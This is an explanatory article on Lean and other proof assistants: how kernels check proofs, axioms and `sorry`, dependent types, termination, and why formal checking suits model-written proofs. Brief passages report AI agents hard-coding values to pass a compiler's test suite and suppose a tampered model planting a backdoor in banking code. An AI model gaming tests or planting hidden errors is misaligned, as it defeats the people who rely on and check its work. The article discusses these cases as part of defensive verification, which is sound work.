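# Lean and other proof assistants: programs and specifications in one language, and their use for checking the reasoning of language models

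## What is a proof assistant, and what does Lean check?

A proof assistant is software in which people or programs write definitions, statements and proofs that a computer checks step by step. Mathematicians use proof assistants to confirm theorems, and engineers use them to show that a chip, a compiler or an operating system behaves as intended. Lean, the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians, is also a general-purpose programming language. In 2026 language models began to write Lean proofs on a large scale, so what it means for Lean to accept a proof now matters to people who have never studied logic.

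*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A proof in a journal leaves out most of the steps, which the reader must supply. Writing out every step by hand is possible in principle, but there are far too many, so a computer does this work.

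A theorem has a formal statement and a proof. The statement is the claim, written in the proof assistant's language, and the proof is the evidence for it. Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. It also can't check facts about the world. Lean can check a proof that there are infinitely many primes, because the truth of that claim depends only on definitions, but it can't check that Paris is the capital of France.

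### Two plus two, from source text to accepted term

Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The formal statement is between the colon and the `:=`. The proof comes after the `:=` and is the single word `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself.

Lean's parser first turns the characters into a tree. The elaborator then fills in what the user left out. The line does not specify what kind of number 2 is, and `+` has different meanings for whole numbers, fractions and matrices. By default, the elaborator treats the numerals as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and writes this type and the matching addition into the statement. It also completes the proof. `rfl` proves statements of the form a = a, and the elaborator fills in 2 + 2 for a. The result is a term, a fully explicit expression in Lean's core language.

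That term goes to the kernel, the small part of Lean that determines whether a proof is accepted. The Lean reference manual describes the kernel as doing nothing except checking proof terms. In Lean a proposition is a type, as "integer" and "list of strings" are types in programming, and a proof is a value of that type, so checking a proof is type checking. In the decisive step, according to *Type Checking in Lean 4* by the developer ammkrn, the kernel works out the proof's type and compares it with the type the user stated. For this theorem the proof has the type 2 + 2 = 2 + 2, and the user stated 2 + 2 = 4. The two differ as text, so the kernel has to compute to check whether they match.

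It computes from the definitions. A natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number, which makes 2 the successor of the successor of 0. Addition works by recursion on the second number, as *Notes on Lean* sets out for a home-made copy of the natural numbers: x + 0 is x, and x + succ y is succ (x + y). Hence:

```
2 + succ (succ 0)
  = succ (2 + succ 0)
  = succ (succ (2 + 0))
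  = succ (succ 2)
```

The last line is 4. The two types agree and the kernel accepts the theorem. (For written-out numerals Lean's kernel has a faster built-in arithmetic, which gives the same result.)

The Lean programming textbook shows Lean rejecting the same proof for 1 + 1 = 15. Lean reports a type mismatch because `rfl` can only prove that a thing equals itself, and the theorem states that 1 + 1 equals 15. The error here comes from the elaborator, which runs the comparison before the kernel does and can print a more helpful message. If the elaborator had accepted the proof, the kernel would have rejected it for the same reason.

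Lean can reject a proof even when the statement is true. For any natural number n, `rfl` proves n + 0 = n, because this equation is the first clause of the definition of addition. But `rfl` fails on 0 + n = n, which is also true. Addition computes by looking at its second number, and here that number is an unknown n, so Lean cannot tell which clause to apply. The proof has to go by cases, as in the Lean community's *The Natural Numbers and Induction in Lean*. If n is zero, both sides compute to 0. If n is the successor of some m, then 0 + succ m computes to succ (0 + m), and the theorem for m turns that into succ m. Using the theorem for succ m here would be circular, and Lean would report an error.

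### Tactics

Most people build proofs with commands called tactics instead of writing proof terms directly. After each tactic, Lean shows what remains to be proved (the goal) and which assumptions are available. In an example from the Lean tutorial on theorem proving, p and q are propositions, `hp` is a proof of p, `hq` is a proof of q, and the goal is "p and q and p". The tactic `apply And.intro` splits this goal into p and "q and p". The tactic `exact hp` proves the first part. The second is proved the same way, with `apply And.intro` to split it and `exact` to supply `hq` and `hp`. Lean stores the term these tactics built, which is little more than the list `hp, hq, hp`, so the tactics don't appear when the user prints the theorem. A shorter script for the same theorem produces the same term.

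A tactic can be as complicated as its author likes, because it must produce a term, and the kernel checks that term regardless of how the tactic found it. Some tactics run long searches, and some contain bugs. According to the Lean manual, the worst outcome of a faulty tactic is a confusing error message.

The same protection does not extend to definitions. Any valid proof of a theorem is as good as any other, but it matters which definition the author chose. Someone could define an "addition" that always returns 0, and Lean would accept both the definition and a proof that two plus two, in that sense, is 0.

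### Axioms and `sorry`

An axiom is a statement that the system accepts without proof. Lean lets users declare any axiom and cannot check whether it is true. The Lean manual demonstrates the danger by declaring an axiom that falsehood holds and then proving 2 = 5 from it in one line. Users can guard against this with the command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, which lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including those used by other theorems it relies on.

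For ordinary mathematics that list contains at most three names. The Lean tutorial explains what each one permits.

- `propext`, or propositional extensionality, makes two propositions equal whenever each implies the other. A proof can then swap one for the other anywhere.
- `Quot.sound` concerns the common mathematical move of treating different things as the same. Say that two numbers are related if they leave the same remainder on division by 7. Lean can form a new type out of the numbers and this relation, and the axiom guarantees that related numbers, such as 4 and 11, become one and the same element of it. The construction also yields the principle that two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input.
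- `Classical.choice` produces an element of a type from the bare fact that the type has at least one. It gives no hint as to which element or how to find it, so Lean cannot run a program that gets its data this way, and makes the author mark the definition as noncomputable.

Together, the three axioms imply the law of the excluded middle, that every proposition is either true or false, which in turn allows proof by contradiction. Most mathematicians use these principles without noticing. For readers who trust set theory more than type theory, Hales points to a 1997 paper by Werner. It translates standard set theory into a type theory related to Lean's, and a version of that type theory into set theory with additional axioms about very large infinite sets.

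The list sometimes includes a fourth name, `sorryAx`, which comes from `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A user sketching a long argument can write `sorry` for any unfinished step, and Lean accepts the file with a warning. `sorry` can stand in for a proof of any statement, even a false one, so a finished proof must not contain it. The warning is easy to miss when the `sorry` is in an earlier theorem. Lean's editor puts blue double check marks beside a theorem whose proof the kernel has accepted, and according to the Lean manual, these marks appear even if the theorem relies on an earlier one that ends in `sorry`. Running `#print axioms` on the later theorem reveals the gap by listing `sorryAx`.

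### From Automath to Mathlib

The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn developed Automath in 1967 and 1968. Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk, in *History of Interactive Theorem Proving*, think it may be the earliest proof assistant to start a tradition that continues today, and the first to treat proofs as objects with types. Paulson (2022), in *Thoughts on user interfaces for theorem provers*, recalls that Automath checked the text one line at a time and did not keep track of what the user was trying to prove. The "de Bruijn criterion" is the requirement that a proof assistant produce proofs that a small, simple checker can verify, however complex the software that found them.

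Robin Milner achieved a similar kind of safety in a different way. His first system, Stanford LCF of 1972, stored every proof in full and kept running out of memory, and its users could not add commands. In its successor, Edinburgh LCF, announced in 1975, Milner made "theorem" a protected data type. Only the code for the basic rules of inference can create a value of that type. Users can program whatever proof methods they want on top of these rules, and a bug in their programs cannot produce a false theorem. The system also no longer has to store the proof, which Milner's colleague Mike Gordon compared to rubbing out the early lines on a blackboard to make room.

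Isabelle, which Lawrence Paulson began to build in 1986, descends from LCF. In Coq, which Gérard Huet and Thierry Coquand started at the French institute INRIA in 1984, proofs are typed terms, as in Automath, and users build them with tactics, as in LCF. Coq's developers renamed it Rocq in 2025. For a long time few outsiders took proof assistants seriously. In *50 years of proof assistants*, Paulson (2025) recalls that in 1985 the Cambridge version of LCF had no decimal notation, so nobody could even write 2 + 2 = 4 in it. Then in 1994 a flaw in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium chip led to a recall that cost nearly half a billion dollars, and John Harrison began verifying floating-point arithmetic. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a Coq proof of the four colour theorem, whose 1977 proof had drawn doubts because it relied on a large amount of special-purpose computer code. Such projects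 were slow, and the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took Hales and his collaborators about 20 work-years.

Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013 to combine a small trusted kernel with the convenience of automatic solvers. The current version, Lean 4, dates from 2023, and about 90 per cent of its code is written in Lean. In 2017 Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl split off part of Lean's core library to start Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems. A proof that needs a standard inequality can cite it from Mathlib instead of proving it again. Hales puts the library's size in October 2026 at nearly 300,000 theorems, more than 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines, from over 700 contributors. Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* (2026) counts 28 maintainers who can accept contributions after review, and lists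 expert-audited definitions and statements among the project's values. Lean does not check that a definition captures the intended concept, so this human review is a large part of what makes Mathlib worth citing.

Lean and Rocq both use dependent types, which are types that can mention values, and both keep each proof as a term that a second program can recheck. Isabelle/HOL has a simpler type system, in which propositions are not types, and relies on Milner's protected theorems. Dafny, a programming language with built-in specifications, sends its proof obligations to a solver that searches for proofs automatically. This saves the user much work, but *Theorem Proving in Lean* describes automated systems as often giving up guaranteed soundness for power and speed.

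### Why a language model's text needs a checker

A language model is a program that continues text. It is trained on a vast body of writing to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and it writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers then train it further on answers that people or automatic graders score highly. Nothing in this procedure checks each sentence against the rules of logic before it appears. The model produces valid and invalid steps by the same process and in the same confident tone, so a long proof with one false lemma reads much like a correct one. Models that reason at length before answering do catch many of their own mistakes, but they check by generating more text in the same way, so the checks can also be wrong.

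The kernel examines only the term, so the result doesn't depend on whether a professor, a tactic or a language model produced it. A referee can read a model's two-page proof as carefully as a colleague's, so Rothgang's conclusion that AI-generated mathematics is trustworthy only once someone has formalised it is too strong as a general rule. For proofs that run to millions of lines, though, it is hard to dispute. The Lean manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", alongside deliberate attempts to trick the user or exploit bugs, and recommends stricter tests for this category than the blue check marks.

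## How can one language hold both a program and the constraints on it?

In most software, the conditions a program must meet are written outside the program, in comments, tests or design documents, which the compiler ignores. Langley (2026) observes in *We have proof automation now* that such comments get lost as a team grows, leaving the team with components that don't quite fit together. A Lean programmer can instead write the conditions in the same language as the code, as part of a function's type, and Lean will reject any call without a proof that they hold.

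Take a function that withdraws money from an account. The account must hold at least the amount withdrawn, and the new balance plus that amount must equal the old balance. In Lean:

```
def withdraw (balance amount : Nat) (h : amount ≤ balance) :
    { b : Nat // b + amount = balance } :=
  ⟨balance - amount, Nat.sub_add_cancel h⟩
```

The function takes two natural numbers (`Nat`) and a proof, `h`, that the amount is at most the balance. The part in braces is the type of the result, a number b paired with a proof that b + amount = balance. The last line builds that pair from the new balance and a library theorem, `Nat.sub_add_cancel`, which turns a proof that amount ≤ balance into a proof that balance - amount + amount = balance.

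### Propositions as types

A function can take a proof as an argument because proofs in Lean are values, with propositions as their types. This holds for compound propositions too:

| Proposition | A proof of it is |
|---|---|
| p and q | a proof of p paired with a proof of q |
| p or q | a proof of p or a proof of q, with a label for which one |
| if p then q | a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q |
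| for every n, P(n) | a function that takes a value n and returns a proof of P(n) |
| for some n, P(n) | a value n paired with a proof of P(n) |
| false | impossible, because this type has no values |
| not p | a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of false |

One language can hold both a program and the constraints on it because types correspond to logical statements and programs correspond to proofs. This is called the Curry–Howard correspondence. LambdaClass' *If It Compiles, It Is Correct*, an introduction to Lean for engineers, traces it to the logician Haskell Curry, who noticed between 1930 and 1950 that the types of the simplest functions look like the axioms for "if ... then". For example, the function that takes x, then y, and returns x has the type p → (q → p), which is also the standard axiom "if p, then if q, then p". In the 1960s William Howard showed that simplifying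 a proof corresponds to running a program. When a proof of "if p then q" is applied to a proof of p, we can simplify the result by inserting the proof of p wherever the first proof assumed p, just as a computer runs a function call by replacing the parameter with the argument.

The rows for "if ... then", "for every" and "not" are function types. The other rows are inductive types. An inductive type has a list of constructors, which are the only ways to make its values. "And" has one constructor, which needs both proofs, "or" has two, and "false" has none. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Basic Propositions*, any user could have defined these connectives.

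### Types that mention values

In Java or C, the type of a withdrawal function can record that it takes two integers and returns a third. The type of `withdraw` contains much more:

```
(balance amount : Nat) → amount ≤ balance → { b : Nat // b + amount = balance }
```

This is a dependent function type, in which the type of a later argument, or of the result, can depend on earlier arguments. Lean functions take their arguments one at a time, and Lean substitutes each one into the rest of the type. After the function receives 100 and 30, the remaining type is `30 ≤ 100 → { b : Nat // b + 30 = 100 }`, so it still needs a proof that 30 ≤ 100.

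The relation ≤ is itself an inductive type, and *Natural Numbers* in The Lean Language Reference lists its two constructors. One gives a proof that n ≤ n. The other takes a proof that n ≤ m and gives a proof that n ≤ m + 1. A proof of 30 ≤ 100 starts from 30 ≤ 30 and applies the second constructor 70 times. A proof of 130 ≤ 100 would have to start from 130 ≤ 130, but the second constructor only raises the right-hand side, so it can never reach 100. The type 130 ≤ 100 therefore has no values, and there is nothing to pass as the third argument.

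In practice nobody writes out the 70 steps. The tactic `decide` finds the proof:

```
#eval (withdraw 100 30 (by decide)).val     -- 70
#eval (withdraw 100 130 (by decide)).val    -- error: 130 ≤ 100 is false
```

Here `.val` picks the number out of the pair. Both amounts are known in advance, but a cash machine learns the amount only when the customer types it in. The program then has to test it while running:

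```
def tryWithdraw (balance amount : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  if h : amount ≤ balance then some (withdraw balance amount h).val else none
```

`Option Nat` is the type of a natural number that may be missing. In the `then` branch, `h` is a proof that the test succeeded, which the program can pass to `withdraw`. The program must still check input from outside, but the proof argument makes it impossible to forget the check, and later code can pass the proof on without testing again.

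The result type of `withdraw` is a subtype, which consists of the elements of some type that satisfy a condition. The Lean Language Reference's *Subtypes* gives the even numbers and the arrays of five strings as examples. In a more general dependent pair, or Sigma type, the second component can be data whose type depends on the first, such as a number n followed by a list of length n. A proof of an existence claim such as "there is a b with b + 30 = 100" also pairs a value with a proof, but the claim is a proposition. If `withdraw` returned a proof of that claim, the caller would know that a new balance exists but could not use it in a computation.

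### Why proofs are separate from data

Lean puts propositions in a universe named `Prop` and types of data, such as the natural numbers, in `Type`. Any two proofs of the same proposition in `Prop` are interchangeable, a rule known as proof irrelevance. If two programmers prove 70 + 30 = 100 in different ways, Lean still treats their results from `withdraw` as equal, because the numbers are equal.

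Proof irrelevance explains why a program can't extract the number from a proof of an existence claim. The claim "some number is less than 5" has one proof that uses 1 and another that uses 2, and Lean treats them as the same proof. A function that extracted the number would have to return the same answer for both, so 1 would equal 2. Lean therefore doesn't let programs take a proof apart to produce data, except in some harmless cases, as the Lean Language Reference explains in *Propositions*.

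`Prop` is also less restricted than `Type`. A proposition can be about all propositions, including itself, and still belong to `Prop`. A data type that ranges over everything in `Type` must go into a larger universe, `Type 1`, one that ranges over `Type 1` must go into `Type 2`, and so on, because a type of all types leads to a paradox.

As a result, Lean has two versions of some constructions. The pair of proofs used for "and" belongs to `Prop`, and an ordinary pair of numbers belongs to `Type`. LambdaClass's table of the correspondence uses the data pair for "and", which conveys the idea, but Lean would reject it for propositions.

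### Equality by computation and equality by proof

Lean treats some expressions as the same, without the user having to justify it, because one computes to the other. The rules, which the Lean manual lists under definitional equality, include replacing a name with its definition, substituting an argument into a function, and running a recursive function one step when its input starts with a constructor. They are enough to prove `(withdraw 100 30 h).val = 70` with `rfl`. Lean replaces `withdraw` with its definition, substitutes 100 and 30, takes the first component of the pair, and computes 100 - 30.

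Lean can't compute `balance - amount + amount` when the balance and amount are unknown, and for some numbers the result is not the balance. This equation therefore needs a proof that goes beyond computation. The proof uses `h` and rests on induction.

The difference matters most when the expression is inside a type. `Vector Nat n` is the type of arrays with exactly n numbers. Because n + 0 computes to n, Lean accepts a `Vector Nat (n + 0)` wherever a program expects a `Vector Nat n`. Proving 0 + n = n requires induction, so Lean rejects a `Vector Nat (0 + n)` in the same place. The user has to insert a conversion that cites the proof, and then has to handle that conversion when proving theorems about the vector. Many Lean users avoid this by using plain lists and proving theorems about their length.

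### The same function with a separate theorem

The same approach works for withdrawals. The function can have an ordinary type, with the specification in a theorem next to it:

```
def plainWithdraw (balance amount : Nat) : Nat :=
  balance - amount

theorem plainWithdraw_correct (balance amount : Nat) (h : amount ≤ balance) :
    plainWithdraw balance amount + amount = balance :=
  Nat.sub_add_cancel h
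```

Anyone can now call `plainWithdraw 100 130`, which returns 0 without an error or warning. The customer has taken 130 out of an account that held 100, and the program records an empty account instead of a debt of 30.

Subtraction on natural numbers must return a natural number for every pair of inputs, and Lean's designers chose 0 when the true result would be negative. By a similar convention, 5 / 0 is 0. Mathlib's term for the 0 from subtraction is "garbage value", and the library offers a variant that returns an `Option` instead. Converting both numbers to integers before subtracting also gives the correct negative result.

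The convention can't produce a false theorem. Without the hypothesis `h`, `plainWithdraw_correct` would imply 0 + 130 = 100, which nobody can prove. But a programmer who never tries to prove the theorem won't find out that `h` is needed. Even a proof wouldn't reveal the error if the condition on the result were b = balance - amount. For a balance of 100 and an amount of 130, the wrong answer 0 satisfies this equation, because the same truncated subtraction appears on the right. The condition b + amount = balance uses only addition, and no natural number b satisfies it for these inputs.

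With the proofs in the type, every caller has to show that the amount is available, and every result comes with its guarantee. However, each caller then has to handle proofs, even in a quick script. With a separate theorem, the code looks like ordinary code, and people can add more theorems later without changing it, but callers don't have to read them.

Many programs mix the two styles. The Lean home page has a binary search, which looks for a number x in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the range from `lo` to `hi`. The function takes a proof that `hi` is no larger than the size of the array, so every array access is within bounds. A separate theorem proves that if the array is sorted and the search returns `none`, then x is not in the range. This theorem would also hold for a function that always returned position 0. A full specification needs a second theorem, that any position the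 search returns contains x.

### What happens when the program runs

The compiler removes all types and proofs. They take up no memory, and any computation inside a proof is removed too, as Functional Programming in Lean's *Special Types* explains. A subtype has the same representation in memory as the underlying type. The compiled `withdraw` therefore does the same work as the compiled `plainWithdraw`, subtracting one number from another and returning the result. In *Proof storage in structures*, Croizier (2021) asked whether a small object such as a rational number, which in Lean includes proofs about its numerator and denominator, has to store those proofs at run time. A Lean developer replied that it does not, and that this is more or less why `Prop` exists.

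Because Lean erases proofs when it compiles a program, the running program also cannot detect a fake one. If a caller writes `withdraw 100 130 sorry`, Lean gives a warning but still compiles the program, which returns 0 when run.

The compiler also replaces slow definitions with fast ones. Adding 100 to a number by following the definition of addition would take a hundred steps, one for each successor. On a 64-bit machine, Lean instead stores any natural number below 2^63 directly in a machine word and uses an arbitrary-precision library for larger ones. Lean defines an array in its logic as a wrapped list, which makes it easy to reason about, but stores it as a compact block of memory when the program runs. Lean translates the program into C, and its bundled C compiler turns the C code into machine code.

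The kernel never receives that machine code. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, the kernel and the compiler also receive different versions of a recursive function. The compiler gets the function much as the programmer wrote it, while the kernel gets a translation into the basic recursion rules of each inductive type. Theorems are about this translation. Programmers can also tell the compiler to use a faster replacement for a function while the kernel keeps the original. If the replacement behaves differently, theorems about the original remain true but no longer describe the running program.

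Lean's mathematical guarantee covers a function as the kernel checks it. For the guarantee to carry over to the compiled code, the compiler, the run-time library and the C compiler must also be correct. LambdaClass's claim that compiled Lean code comes with a mathematical guarantee and leaves no margin for logical error is therefore too strong. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, October 2026) still listed verifying parts of the compiler as future work.

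### Why functions have to terminate

If Lean allowed functions to call themselves without restriction, anyone could prove anything. A proof of 1 = 0 could simply call itself:

```
theorem boom : 1 = 0 := boom
```

The types match because `boom` is declared as a proof of 1 = 0 and its body is `boom`. It would loop forever if run, never producing a proof. Lean rejects it because it accepts a recursive function in proofs only if it can establish that the recursion ends.

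The simplest way to show that a function terminates is structural recursion, where each call works on a smaller piece of the input, such as n when the input was n + 1. Otherwise, some measure has to shrink with each call. In the binary search, the measure is `hi - lo`. If the programmer mistakenly restarts the search at the midpoint instead of one past it, a range with a single element can stay the same, because its midpoint equals `lo`. The measure doesn't shrink, so Lean rejects the function, which could otherwise loop forever.

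A function might count how many times a customer can withdraw the same amount before the money runs out. It calls itself with a smaller balance after each withdrawal, but if the amount is 0, the balance stays the same and the function repeats the same call forever. Lean accepts the function once its author requires the amount to be positive.

Some useful programs, such as a server that waits for requests, are meant to run forever. For others, nobody wants to write a termination proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Recursive Definitions* describes two ways to opt out of proving termination.

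- `partial` lets a function loop. The kernel then treats it as a black box: it knows the function's type but not its body, so a user can run the function but prove almost nothing about its results. Lean also requires the return type to have at least one value, which rules out a `partial` proof of 1 = 0.
- `unsafe` lifts that requirement too, and allows operations such as treating a value of one type as if it belonged to another. Anything that refers to an `unsafe` definition must itself carry the label, so `unsafe` code can't quietly end up in a theorem.

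If `plainWithdraw` were marked `partial`, it would still return 70 when given 100 and 30, but the proof of `plainWithdraw_correct` would fail because the kernel could no longer unfold the definition to the subtraction.

### Using a computation as a proof

*Theorem Proving in Lean* points out that verifying a proof sometimes means verifying a long calculation. Lean can often run the calculation and use the outcome as the proof. For the relation ≤, the library has a decision procedure, a function that takes two numbers and returns either a proof that the first is at most the second or a proof that it is not. When a user writes `by decide` for 30 ≤ 100, Lean runs this function and uses the proof it returns. `by decide` works the same way for any proposition with a decision procedure.

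The kernel repeats the computation when it checks the proof. Programs run much more slowly in the kernel than when compiled, so `decide` fails or takes too long on big calculations. The variant `decide +native` compiles the decision procedure, runs it at full speed and records the answer as an axiom, which the kernel does not check. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that this adds the compiler to the trusted base (everything that must be correct for a checked result to be believed), along with every fast replacement that the compiled code uses. If a replacement gives a different answer from the original, a user can prove something false.

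Until early 2026, `#print axioms` listed the same two general axioms for every proof that relied on compiled code. In *Heads up*, Breitner (2026) announced a change that gives each computation its own axiom, named after the theorem and the tactic. A reader can now see how many results a proof takes from compiled code and click through to each one.

The tactic `bv_decide`, which proves facts about fixed-width machine numbers, also relies on compiled code. The Lean home page uses it to prove a well-known trick for recognising powers of two among 64-bit numbers. Trying all 2^64 cases would take far too long, so the tactic sends the problem to an external solver, which returns a certificate. Compiled Lean code then checks the certificate, so the user has to trust that code but not the solver.

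### Loops and changing variables

Lean is a functional language, in which a variable keeps its value. Most programmers are used to loops that update variables, and Lean's `do` notation lets them write these:

```
def total (withdrawals : Array Nat) : Nat := Id.run do
  let mut sum := 0
  for w in withdrawals do
    sum := sum + w
  return sum
```

Lean translates this into functional code that passes the current value of `sum` from one round of the loop to the next, so theorems about `total` are theorems about an ordinary function.

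To prove facts about such code, programmers usually state a precondition, which must hold before the code runs, and a postcondition, which must hold afterwards. The tactic `mvcgen` works backwards from the postcondition to the weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition that guarantees the postcondition. If a line sets `b` to `balance - amount` and the postcondition is `b + amount = balance`, the weakest precondition is `balance - amount + amount = balance`. For natural numbers, that equation holds exactly when `amount ≤ balance`, which is the condition in the type of `withdraw`.

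For a loop, the programmer has to supply an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each round. For `total`, the invariant is that `sum` equals the sum of the withdrawals processed so far. Lean's *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen* has a proof for the same function, which it calls by another name. Given the invariant, `mvcgen` leaves three claims to prove. The first is that the invariant holds before the first round, because the sum of no withdrawals is 0. The second is that if it holds before a round, it holds after the round adds the next withdrawal. The third is that once the loop has processed every withdrawal, the invariant implies the theorem's conclusion. The general-purpose tactic `grind` proves all three.

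For a loop this simple, a direct proof by induction is about as short as one using `mvcgen`. `mvcgen` becomes more useful when a loop can stop early or the program has other effects, such as exceptions. A newer Lean tactic, `vcgen`, likewise replaces the goal with invariants and the claims that follow from them.

### Other languages for verified programs

The designers of other systems have made different choices about where the condition on `withdraw` goes and who finds the proof. Here is the function in Dafny:

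```
method Withdraw(balance: nat, amount: nat) returns (b: nat)
  requires amount <= balance
  ensures b + amount == balance
{
  b := balance - amount;
}
```

This program contains no proof. Dafny translates the code and its conditions into formulas for an SMT solver, an automatic solver that specialises in arithmetic and common data structures. If the programmer deletes the `requires` line, Dafny reports an error, because the result might be negative and a `nat` can't be. So this function is as safe as Lean's `withdraw` and as easy to write as `plainWithdraw`. Verus does much the same for Rust programs.

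| System | Where the condition on `withdraw` can go | Who finds the proof | What an accepted proof relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | the function's type, or a separate theorem | the user, with tactics | a small kernel |
| Rocq | the function's type, or a separate theorem | the user, with tactics | a small kernel |
| Agda | the function's type, or a separate theorem | the user, mostly by writing proofs as programs | the whole type checker |
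| Isabelle/HOL | a separate theorem | the user, with strong automatic search | a small kernel |
| Dafny | a `requires` clause | an SMT solver, with hints from the user | the translation into formulas, and the solver |
| Verus | a `requires` clause on a Rust function | an SMT solver, with hints from the user | the translation into formulas, and the solver |

Rocq is closest to Lean, but its ordinary `Prop`, unlike Lean's, does not make all proofs of a proposition equal by computation. The Rocq Prover manual describes a separate universe, `SProp`, for propositions whose proofs are all equal in this way. To run a verified program, Rocq users usually extract it into another language such as OCaml, so they rely on the extraction and on that language's compiler. Lean users also write their tactics in Lean, whereas developers write tactics and extensions in OCaml for Rocq, Haskell for Agda, and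 ML or Scala for Isabelle, according to Paulino et al. in *Lean 4 Metaprogramming*.

In Isabelle/HOL, types can't mention the values of variables, so the type of an argument can't include the condition amount ≤ balance. Isabelle users instead write the plain function and prove a theorem about it. For most purposes they lose little, and the simpler types make automatic proof search easier. Isabelle's best-known search tool, Sledgehammer, sends a goal to several external provers. If one finds a proof, Sledgehammer rebuilds it inside Isabelle, where the kernel checks it.

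Dafny and Verus work best for programs whose conditions are mostly about arithmetic, arrays and other standard data structures. Neither has anything like Mathlib, so a specification that needs advanced mathematics would be hard to write in them. The solver can also be unpredictable. Langley writes that in F*, which combines dependent types with an SMT solver, the solver proves simple cases automatically, but it is easy to write something that makes it run for hours with no sign of whether it will finish. Regular users learn which phrasings the solver handles well and write their code to use them.

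### What it costs

Langley recalls spending whole days proving quite simple things in dependently typed languages, and sometimes finding out after hours of work that the claim was false. The best-known figures for proof effort come from the seL4 operating system kernel, which its developers verified in Isabelle/HOL. They spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation, and wrote more than twenty lines of proof for each line of C.

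The proofs also need upkeep. Suppose the bank introduces a fee of 1 for each withdrawal. The type of `withdraw` now has to require amount + 1 ≤ balance and guarantee b + amount + 1 = balance. Every caller that passed a proof of amount ≤ balance stops compiling, and so do theorems that relied on the old equation. With `plainWithdraw`, the callers still compile, and only the theorems about the function break. Some of the broken calls to `withdraw` are real problems, such as a withdrawal of 100 from a balance of 100, and others only need a slightly different proof. The programmer has to check each one to tell which.

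A change that doesn't affect a function's behaviour can still break a proof. The Lean manual gives the example of a function that counts down from n to 0. Lean accepts it when the code tests whether the proposition `n = 0` holds. If the code uses the Boolean test `n == 0` instead, the function does the same thing, but Lean can't automatically prove that it terminates, so the programmer has to supply the proof.

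Checking can be slow because comparing two types can require running the programs inside them. Functions that terminate because some measure shrinks are often the slowest to check, since the kernel may have to compute with the termination proof, which can be very large. Lean's type checker can even run forever on some code. According to the manual, this has happened only with code written for the purpose, and when checking seems to hang in practice, the cause is always a slow program. Checking finished proofs is fast by comparison. De Moura reports that one of Lean's newer kernels checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, but he warns that the current method for rechecking proofs with external kernels doesn't scale to the largest new projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

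Langley thinks language models could make these languages far more practical. Lean accepts any valid proof, so proofs don't need to be as easy to repair if a model can write new ones after every change. In Langley's limited tests, models also avoided proofs that overload the type checker. In the withdrawal fee example, a model could probably fix most of the broken calls by itself. It could not prove that 100 + 1 ≤ 100, so someone would still have to decide whether the bank refuses that withdrawal or waives the fee.

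## Why ask a model for a proof instead of judging its answer another way?

Some problems are much harder to solve than to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but one multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 works. Formal proofs are also harder to find than to check. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives a definition that goes back to David Hilbert, in which a proof is a list of statements. Each statement B is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, A and "if A then B". A program can check the list line by line by looking for the axiom or the two earlier statements, but whoever writes the proof has to choose every line from an unlimited number of candidates. Lean's rules are richer than Hilbert's, but its kernel does the same kind of routine checking.

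Whether the kernel accepts a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it, so people can use proofs from an author they don't trust. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, calls language models and proof checkers "a marriage made in heaven" for this reason. This holds even if the author is hostile. Suppose someone has tampered with a model so that it plants errors in banking software. The model could write a `withdraw` function that works for every amount except 48,213, but it could not then prove that b + amount = balance, because the equation is false for that amount.

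This protection works only if the bank writes the specification, or at least reads it. Otherwise, the author can write one that permits the theft. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes dividing the work so that a person checks the short, readable part of an argument and a formal system checks the long, mechanical part.

### Tests, reviewers and votes

A test suite would probably miss the bad amount. If amounts are 64-bit numbers, a million random tests will almost certainly never try 48,213. An author who can see the tests can also write code that passes them and does little else. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) reports that a C compiler built by AI agents for Anthropic hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite. An advantage of tests over proofs is that they run the real program on a real machine, compiler included. They also take little effort.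 Donaldson worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years, then moved to fuzzing (testing with random inputs) because it found real bugs in systems with millions of lines of code, where proof was impractical.

Human reviewers can notice problems that nobody thought to specify, but they overlook things and have little time. De Moura gives the example of Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL encryption library that survived two years of code review. Mathematicians make mistakes too. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that human graders were right about 90 per cent of the time on one large set of model-written proofs.

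Another method is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer. This works when the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one. It fails when the attempts share a mistake or when right answers are rare. It also only works for questions with a short final answer, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have nothing in common.

### A second model as judge

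A model can judge an answer on any subject, and researchers now routinely use models to grade proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared models' grades with experts' grades on 888 model-written proofs, mostly at undergraduate and doctoral level. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 27 per cent of the invalid proofs and rejected 21 per cent of the valid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 4 per cent of the valid proofs but accepted 62 per cent of the invalid ones. The team had removed proofs that were easy to judge, so these error rates are probably higher than they would be on a random sample.

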